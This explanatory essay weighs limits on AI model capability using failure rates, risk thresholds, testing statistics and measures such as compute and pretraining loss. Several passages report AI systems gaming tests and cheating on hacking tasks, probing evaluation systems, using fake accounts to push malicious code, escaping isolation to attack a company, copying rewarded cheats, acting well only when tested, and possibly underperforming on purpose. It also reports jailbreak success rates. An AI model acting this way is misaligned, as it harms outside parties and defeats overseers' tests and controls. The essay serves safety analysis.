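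The same models can cheat at very different rates depending on their instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models cheated 33.0% of the time under the loosest instructions and 8.5% of the time under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more under the stricter instructions.

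Settings matter for hostile inputs too. Cisco tried to talk 15 models into breaking their rules over several turns of conversation, and succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. For one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, a difference more than half as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models.

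Improving scores on such tests do not prove that newer models are safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Even allowing generously for this, the case that larger models fail more often is weak. They fail less often on ordinary tasks. For cheating and hostile inputs, training and settings explain differences between models, and nobody has yet traced those differences to size.

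### What a capable model can do when it fails

AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences even if it doesn't become more frequent, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. In one of its own tests, AISI set up an exercise incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

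Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines 43 runs from a later AISI test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

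Ordinary customers should not expect a rate close to nine in 43 (about 21%), because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The incident is better evidence of how severe failures can be than of how often they happen. Writing plausible malicious code and then running a pressure campaign to get it accepted takes considerable skill, so a much weaker model with the same access would probably have got less far, however willing it was to break the rules.

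Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models knew they were being tested. If the models knew, the results are weaker evidence that training could make a limit on complexity unnecessary.

Failures can also become more serious as they become less frequent within one experiment. As Kouremetis made the instructions stricter, the models cheated less, but the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers on the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. A count of cheating runs gives both the same weight, although copying an answer spoils a test result and probing those systems is closer to a break-in.

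### Failures at scale

Even rare failures become likely over enough tasks. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people tried to make 24 models break their safety rules. They made 5.7 million attempts in all, and 157,308 succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made a thousand would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

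The figures for accidental failures are lower but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

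Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. That is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times the overall rate. The higher rate is more relevant to a company that plans to give agents open internet access and hacking tools, though it too comes from a search that relied on AI and missed a set of transcripts.

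Multiplying a failure rate by the number of tasks also assumes that one failure does not cause another, but agents that work together can copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new task with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

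A failure rate measured in tests of single agents can therefore be far too low for a team. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A size limit would do little to prevent this kind of spread, because a developer can run a thousand copies of a small model as easily as a few copies of a large one.

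### The protection that limited capability gives

The best evidence for limits comes from an attempt to explain why the leading models had not yet caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the dangers of the company's own models. It rated the risk from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that models act on aims their developers did not intend. The report's argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be good at doing harm unnoticed.

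METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

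If that is right, the models' limited capability was the main protection against harm. Making such a model much more capable while changing nothing else would increase the danger, even if it misbehaved no more often. This is a better argument for a limit than any of the evidence on failure rates, because it does not depend on larger models behaving worse.

The review has weaknesses as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. Their conclusion is also a judgment about what the models could have done. No experiment has varied a model's size and measured the harm per failure, and such an experiment would be hard to run safely.

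The protection also seems to be weakening. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities as one reason for judging the risk low, and Anthropic's models have become much more capable since. Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two most recent reports, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from models that carry out AI research themselves, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

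All of this concerns capability, which developers can also raise through post-training, so a limit on size alone would not preserve the protection that METR describes. A limit on capability would come closer, but it would have to take effect before models became dangerous. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that capabilities and tendencies to misbehave might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a regulator would have little warning before models could do serious harm.

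## Choosing how much failure to tolerate

Nobody can yet show that a useful model will never fail, so anyone who sets a safety limit has to decide how much failure to accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors made that decision decades ago, and people who write about AI often borrow their numbers. But the numbers mean little without their units and the methods engineers use to show that a design complies.

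### How tolerated frequency falls as deaths rise

Regulators usually accept small accidents more often than large ones. A frequency-consequence curve, or F-N curve, puts this into numbers by giving the highest acceptable frequency F for accidents that kill N people. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a similar criterion for reactors in 1967, with releases of radioactive iodine in place of deaths, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao writes the curve as

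F × N^α ≤ k

where k sets the overall strictness and α, which is at least 1, sets how much extra weight large accidents get. Suppose a regulator accepts an accident that kills ten people once in 10,000 years. With α = 1, an accident that kills 1,000 is acceptable once in a million years, so both kinds cause the same average number of deaths per year. With α = 2, the larger accident is acceptable only once in 100 million years.

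The choice of α matters a great deal for AI because the catastrophes people fear are so large. For an accident that kills 10 million people, the same two curves give frequencies of once in 10 billion years and once in 10^16 years. No record of past accidents could confirm either figure.

Regulators also disagree about k. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and countries. Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. An AI regulator who also copied a threshold could justify almost any level of strictness by choosing which one to copy.

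Many regulators set two risk thresholds. They forbid an activity above the higher one and ask for no further precautions below the lower one. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For the risk that a nuclear plant kills a member of the public, the British thresholds are one in 10,000 and one in a million per year. A limit on model complexity with only one threshold would lose this middle range, in which a developer has to justify its precautions but can still build the model.

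### Figures from aviation and nuclear power

The figure that writers on AI borrow most often is one in a billion. It appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft. The guidance sets a tolerable probability for each level of failure severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
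|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of one in a billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ways to fail and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion hours.

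The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to a single way of failing, and the limit for the whole aircraft is 100 times as high. The FAA also says that its figures are not targets for accident rates. A manufacturer can't rely on a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The NRC's best-known number is much less strict. In 1983 it set an objective of less than one large-scale core melt per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor, which would allow a fleet of 100 reactors an average of one per century. The final 1986 policy omitted this number, but a staff paper, NRC (1997), still used one in 10,000 as a subsidiary objective for core damage. A damaged core may not hurt anyone if the containment around it holds. The NRC proposed a guideline 100 times stricter for a large release of radioactive material, one in a million per year.

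The NRC decided that a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and it applied the same ratio to cancer deaths. The risk to society should also be no greater than that from other ways of generating electricity. An early proposal limited delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power to 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the low end of its estimate of 10 to 200 deaths from coal pollution for the same amount of electricity.

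This kind of comparison could work for an AI system that takes over an existing job, such as driving, because people already know how often human drivers kill someone. It would not help much with a catastrophe that has no precedent.

The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, not to decide individual licenses. A complexity limit derived from a tolerable frequency of disaster would go further by forbidding particular models based on an estimate.

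### One failure in a billion decisions

Yao expects society to demand that a high-impact AI system fail at most once in a billion decisions. At that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. Yao calls each of these failures catastrophic and concludes that no practical training could make a system reliable enough.

This failure rate shares its number with the aviation standard but is about 3.6 million times higher. One failure every 11.6 days is one every 278 hours, while the FAA's figure allows each catastrophic failure condition once in a billion hours. Yao also treats every failure as a catastrophe, although many chatbot mistakes would count as minor on the FAA's scale.

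A better way to find the tolerable failure rate is to work back from the disaster:

disasters per year = tasks per year × failure rate × share of failures that end in disaster

Suppose a regulator tolerates one disaster in a million years, and a model carries out a billion tasks a year. If one failure in 1,000 ends in disaster, the model can fail at most once in a trillion tasks. Now suppose the developer lets the model near dangerous systems in only a million tasks a year, and a separate check stops 99.9% of the failures in those tasks. The tolerable failure rate for those tasks rises to one in a million.

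Model size does not appear in the formula. A size limit could help by lowering the failure rate or the share of failures that end in disaster. The evidence so far suggests that as models grow, they fail less often on ordinary tasks, but a larger share of their failures ends in disaster because more capable models can do more damage.

Yao also offers a theorem that the tolerable error falls to zero as capability grows without limit. The proof assumes that potential damage grows without limit too. If damage means deaths among people now alive, it cannot exceed about 8 billion, and the strictest limit the α = 1 curve above would set is about one such disaster in 8 trillion years. Someone who counts future generations would want a stricter limit. Testing could not come close to confirming that an AI system meets either one.

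### What clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails on a share p of tasks. The chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per second |
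|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Yao describes a "death valley" between failure rates that people can verify, above about 1%, and those that society needs, below one in a million. This is too pessimistic for short tasks that a computer can grade, because three million tests are feasible and a developer running 1,000 tests a second could finish three billion in 35 days. But if each test is an hour of agent work, three billion tests take about 340,000 years of running time.

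Grading the answers is often harder than running the tests. A person who spent one minute on each of three billion answers would need 50 million hours, which is a year's work for 25,000 people. An automatic grader that misses half of all failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, from 3/n to 6/n. If the grader also wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, someone has to review about 300,000 false alarms.

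A model also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 100,000 tasks, ten times better than a standard of one in 10,000, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least one of 30,000 tests. If the developer fixes the fault and tests again, the model gets another chance to pass by luck. A model that only just misses the standard has about a 5% chance of passing each time, and a more than 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

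All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. But testers choose situations they can think of, and often ones that are easy to grade. Suppose 1% of real use involves situations that no tester imagined, and the model fails in 1% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, but passing three billion tests of situations they did imagine would not reveal it.

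Similar tests also provide less information than varied ones, so 30,000 rewordings of 300 tasks may be little more useful than 300 tests. Attackers look for the inputs that testers missed.

Tests drawn at random from real use would include situations nobody imagined. But users bear the failures these tests reveal, and they may use the model differently next year. Even changing the instructions can greatly shift the failure rate, as it did in Kouremetis's hacking tasks.

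Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some model passes them all and still fails catastrophically on another input. This shows only that such a model is possible. Testing on a random sample of inputs that the developer has never seen can still put an upper bound on how common the failures are.

Aircraft makers cannot show by testing that a system fails only once in a billion hours either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it lets makers use development assurance instead, which means writing down everything a system must do and checking at each stage that the design does it.

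Makers also rely on backups, because the rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. If two independent units each fail about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

Neither method is easy to apply to a language model. Nobody can write down everything its replies must and must not do, and a second model trained on similar text may fail on the same inputs as the first. Suppose a model fails once in 30,000 tasks, and a second model checks its output and misses 1% of those failures. Harmful output then gets through once in 3 million tasks, about 300 times as often as with two independent systems that each fail once in 30,000.

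### NASA's limit on code complexity

The closest precedent for a limit on model complexity is NASA's limit on the complexity of safety-critical software. NASA's *SWE-220*, an entry in the agency's software handbook, requires every safety-critical component to have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower, because simple software is easier to test. The project manager or a technical authority can waive the limit for a component after a review, but must give a reason. The rule first appeared in revision D of the agency's software requirements, issued in March 2022 (NASA, 2022).

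Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. To calculate it, a programmer draws the code as a diagram, with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next:

complexity = arrows − nodes + 2

Code that runs straight through has a complexity of 1, and each simple if-statement adds 1, so a component with 14 of them has a complexity of 15. It needs at least 15 test cases to cover its independent paths. Those cases do not cover every combination of choices, since 14 if-statements in a row can produce 16,384 combinations.

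*Investigating a NASA Cyclomatic Complexity Policy on Maintenance of a Critical System* (Port and Taber, 2022) checked the rule against 2,477 files from Monte, the software NASA uses to navigate deep-space missions. Defects and the effort to remove them rose notably once complexity exceeded 15. But long files tend to have both more branches and more defects, and complexity predicted defects no better than the number of lines did. Port and Taber note that several earlier studies had also found complexity no more useful than length.

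NASA's handbook, by contrast, states that complexity is associated with more defects "particularly when program size is controlled". The Monte data provide little support for this claim. They are consistent with NASA's complexity limit of 15, but a limit on file length might have flagged mostly the same files. Port and Taber did not try to show that complexity causes the defects.

Even a well-supported rule for code would transfer poorly to trained models, because NASA limits the complexity of each component and not of the whole program. Monte, for example, had about 800,000 lines of code and was still growing. A programmer whose function is too complex can split it into smaller functions that do the same work, so the rule reduces capability little or not at all. A trained network has no comparable parts to split, and a developer who removes enough of its parameters will lose some of what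 it learned.

Cyclomatic complexity also fails as a measure of an AI model's complexity. A program that runs a language model can perform the same sequence of operations whatever text it is given, so its cyclomatic complexity could be the same for a million parameters as for a trillion. Counting every ReLU neuron as an if-statement would make the measure too strict, since a limit of 15 would forbid any network with more than 14 neurons.

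The waiver is a more useful precedent because it requires anyone who wants to exceed the limit to explain why the extra complexity is necessary and what risk it brings. But NASA lets a project's own manager grant the waiver, and an AI developer with the same power could exempt itself.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly avoided stating how much harm they would tolerate. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might allow a model to add at most one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A ceiling of 1% a month on the chance of an AI catastrophe would also be a risk threshold.

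In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then map the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use that map to work out the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high without more safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on this capability threshold, because testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack.

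Starting from risk lets a company compare cyberattacks with biological attacks in the same units. It also commits the company to an acceptable level of risk before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. The main objection is that the estimates are poor, because there have been few incidents to learn from. Companies could also exploit the uncertainty to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate the probability of each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the result, but errors multiply. If five assessors each put their stage's probability too low by a factor of two, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

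A risk threshold also has to specify what it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. An AI regulator who allowed each model a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster would be accepting an overall yearly chance of about one in 1,000 if there were 1,000 such models.

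At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them define those thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of the probability of harm, and they have mostly done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had ruled out "severe harm" without defining it and had no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment.

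In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues) found that developers still mostly used capability as a stand-in for risk, although researchers had begun to propose numerical risk tiers. In October, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* likewise described developers as relying on capability thresholds and regulators as relying on training compute.

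Ziosi and colleagues also warn about marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. Developers choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every increase looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. A fixed limit on total risk would catch this increase.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to estimate risk continually while a system is in use and keep it within a fixed budget. They define risk as expected harm and divide the budget among the system's data, hardware and models. Someone else has to set the size of the budget and decide how to score each harm. If the score is the number of deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people uses as much of the budget as one certain death. That corresponds to α = 1 on the F-N curve, so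 a regulator who wanted to be stricter about the largest catastrophes would have to give them extra weight in the score.

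## Choosing what to measure and limit

The best argument for a limit so far is that today's models lack the ability to do great harm unnoticed. A limit based on this argument needs a measure that tracks capability. An inspector must be able to check the measure, preferably before training ends, and it should be hard for a developer to change the number without changing what the model can do. Parameter count and training compute are easy to check but track capability loosely. Tests track it better but come late, and a developer can deliberately make a model fail them. Pretraining loss is available earlier than test scores but misses much of the capability that developers now add after pretraining.

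### Parameters

Anyone who has a model's weights can count its parameters by dividing the size of the weights file by the number of bytes per parameter. A two-terabyte file with two bytes per parameter holds a trillion parameters. Outsiders can't do this for closed models because the developers don't release the file.

A rule also has to specify which parameters count. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a layer contains many separate blocks of parameters and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3 Coder 30B A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. A limit of 10 billion would forbid this model if it applied to total parameters, but not if it applied only to active ones.

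Total parameters determine how much a model can store, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does per token. Under a cap on active parameters, a developer could keep adding experts. A cap on the total is harder to escape, but a developer could still build several models below the cap, such as one for programming and another for biology, and write a program that passes each question to the right one. A developer could also train a small model for longer, or run each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

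A parameter cap therefore makes most sense to someone who believes, as Yao does, that size itself causes failures. It is less useful to someone worried about capability, because it restricts only one of the factors that determine capability.

### Training compute

For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations.

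In a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of parameters active for each token, since the others are not used to process it. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 operations with active parameters and 1.2 × 10^26 with total parameters. If a rule did not specify which count to use, the same model could fall below a limit of 10^25 or above a limit of 10^26.

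An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. If 20,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and training keeps them busy at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they do about 6 × 10^25 operations. Chips and electricity are hard to hide, and a developer has to arrange both in advance. An authority can therefore apply a compute limit before training starts, which it cannot do with a limit on test scores.

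The formula covers pretraining well but leaves out much of what now makes models capable. One omission is *synthetic data*, text that another model has written for use in training. Developers often use it for *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose an existing model with 200 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the model isn't being trained, so this takes 4 × 10^24 operations. Training a model of 10 billion parameters on the result takes another 6 × 10^23. A rule that counted only the final training run would cover 13% of the total, and would also leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

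Counting all the compute that contributed to a model creates other problems. If ten small models learn from the same large one, a regulator has to decide whether to count the large model's training compute in full for each of them or divide it among them. And under a strict limit, a foreign company might have trained the large model, or it might predate the rule, so its compute might be unknown.

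D usually counts only the pretraining text, so it also omits reinforcement learning, in which a model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose the model with 50 billion active parameters makes 100 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each. Writing them and learning from all of them takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eighth of its pretraining compute. A regulator could add this figure to the total, but the total would rise only slightly, even if reinforcement learning had made the model far better at mathematics or programming.

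The formula doesn't count computation at the time of use, such as when a developer lets a finished model reason for longer, or has it make a hundred attempts and keeps the best. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws aimed at pretraining scale would come under strain as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. Training methods have also improved so much that, as Kaplan disclosed, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. A compute limit therefore restricts less each year unless someone keeps lowering it.

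### Tested capability

Measuring what a finished model can do avoids these accounting problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker. This kind of trial measures something close to the harm people fear, but it is slow and covers only one danger.

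Broader measures put many tasks on one scale. One is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It is better for following a trend than for setting a legal limit, such as "no model with a horizon above eight hours". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured eight hours could then mean anything from 3.5 to 18 hours. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

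Equal steps on this scale are not equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who tightened or relaxed a limit by a fixed factor would therefore change the permitted capability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point.

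Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test shows their minimum ability but not their maximum, which is needed to set a limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by setting upper bounds on the risk, which they can't do without tests that the models still fail. It suggests measuring models on unsolved problems. These don't run out in the same way, but nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, so it's hard to interpret a model's failure to solve one.

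A capability score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found no acceleration in the one based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has focused on other conditions. A developer who wanted a low score could choose a test like this one, allow the model little time to reason, or train it to do badly on questions that look like part of a test.

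The model could also underperform without its developer's knowledge if it recognized the test. Auditors can check for hidden ability by briefly training the model on similar tasks, but this requires access to the weights or something close to it. The check also happens after the developer has built the model, by which time someone may have stolen it or the company may have started using it internally.

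### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss would be a floor, because better models have lower losses. Developers could go below it after reaching a milestone, and his example is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

He supported the idea with the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732.

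A loss of 0.99, measured in natural logarithms, means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%. The probability is 48% at a loss of 0.732 and 50% at 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to begin. OpenAI's models have therefore improved only modestly at prediction since 2022, and a limit would have to distinguish between models whose losses differ by a few hundredths.

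Loss is a useful measure because it reflects broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests do. Developers can also use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. They can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and letting the model reason for longer doesn't change it. It still applies if AI systems take over more of model development.

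*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself listed four problems, one of which is that a loss does not correspond to any particular danger. A regulator can explain why a model should not teach a novice to make a weapon, but not why the limit should be a loss of 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

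Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose it is 0.60 on OpenAI's code. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38% of its avoidable error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 13%. The first would be a far larger advance, but the measured losses would be the same. The other two problems Pachocki raises are that loss is hard to compare across companies and doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining.

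### How fast loss is falling

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models, leaving out the unreleased one, and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. How soon OpenAI would reach a limit depends heavily on which rate holds. Starting from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in almost two and a half years.

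The recent rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and ordinary human research could explain the jump. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain.

The losses of Anthropic's models give this view some support. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress sped up about 2.4-fold, far less than OpenAI's. The comparison uses few data points, so a single strong model could change the result.

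Part of the shape of OpenAI's curve may also come from how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog, mentions a concern that the losses might not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens on the same code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 in the new units, making GPT-4o's 0.904 a clear improvement instead of a tiny one. The early part of the curve would then be steeper and the later acceleration less pronounced. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

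Progress on broader measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much as progress on loss in 2026. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while most capability tests let a model write long answers, so a model that uses long answers well can score higher than its loss would suggest. Until someone confirms an explanation, a regulator can't tell how large a gain in capability to expect from a given fall in loss.

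### Comparing loss between companies

Loss per token is unsuitable for a common limit because it isn't comparable across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, because the first part of a word reveals much of the rest. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

Converting to loss per character removes this effect:

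loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens / number of characters

Suppose two companies test their models on the same passage of 1,000 characters.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Total loss for the passage | 200 | 220 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop company B but not company A, although A's model predicts the passage better. A limit of 0.21 per character would stop A but not B. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI employees answered that they were not making a specific proposal and that such an adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is indeed easy, but Davidmanheim's complaint was that a fair proposal would not leave rivals to explain why it needed correcting.

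Comparing two models' losses also requires measuring them on the same passage. Each company has published losses on its own data, and code is usually more predictable than a novel, so a reader can't tell from Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 which model is better. Converting the losses to per-character figures would not fix this. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the two curves.

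Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily put together a shared set of test data. It would have to keep the data secret, because a company that knew the data could train its model to predict that kind of text badly, which would raise the measured loss. On ordinary tests, companies competing for high scores gain if the questions leak into their training data. Under a loss limit, such a leak would lower the measured loss and bring the model closer to the limit, so a company would want to avoid it.

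### Kaplan's objections

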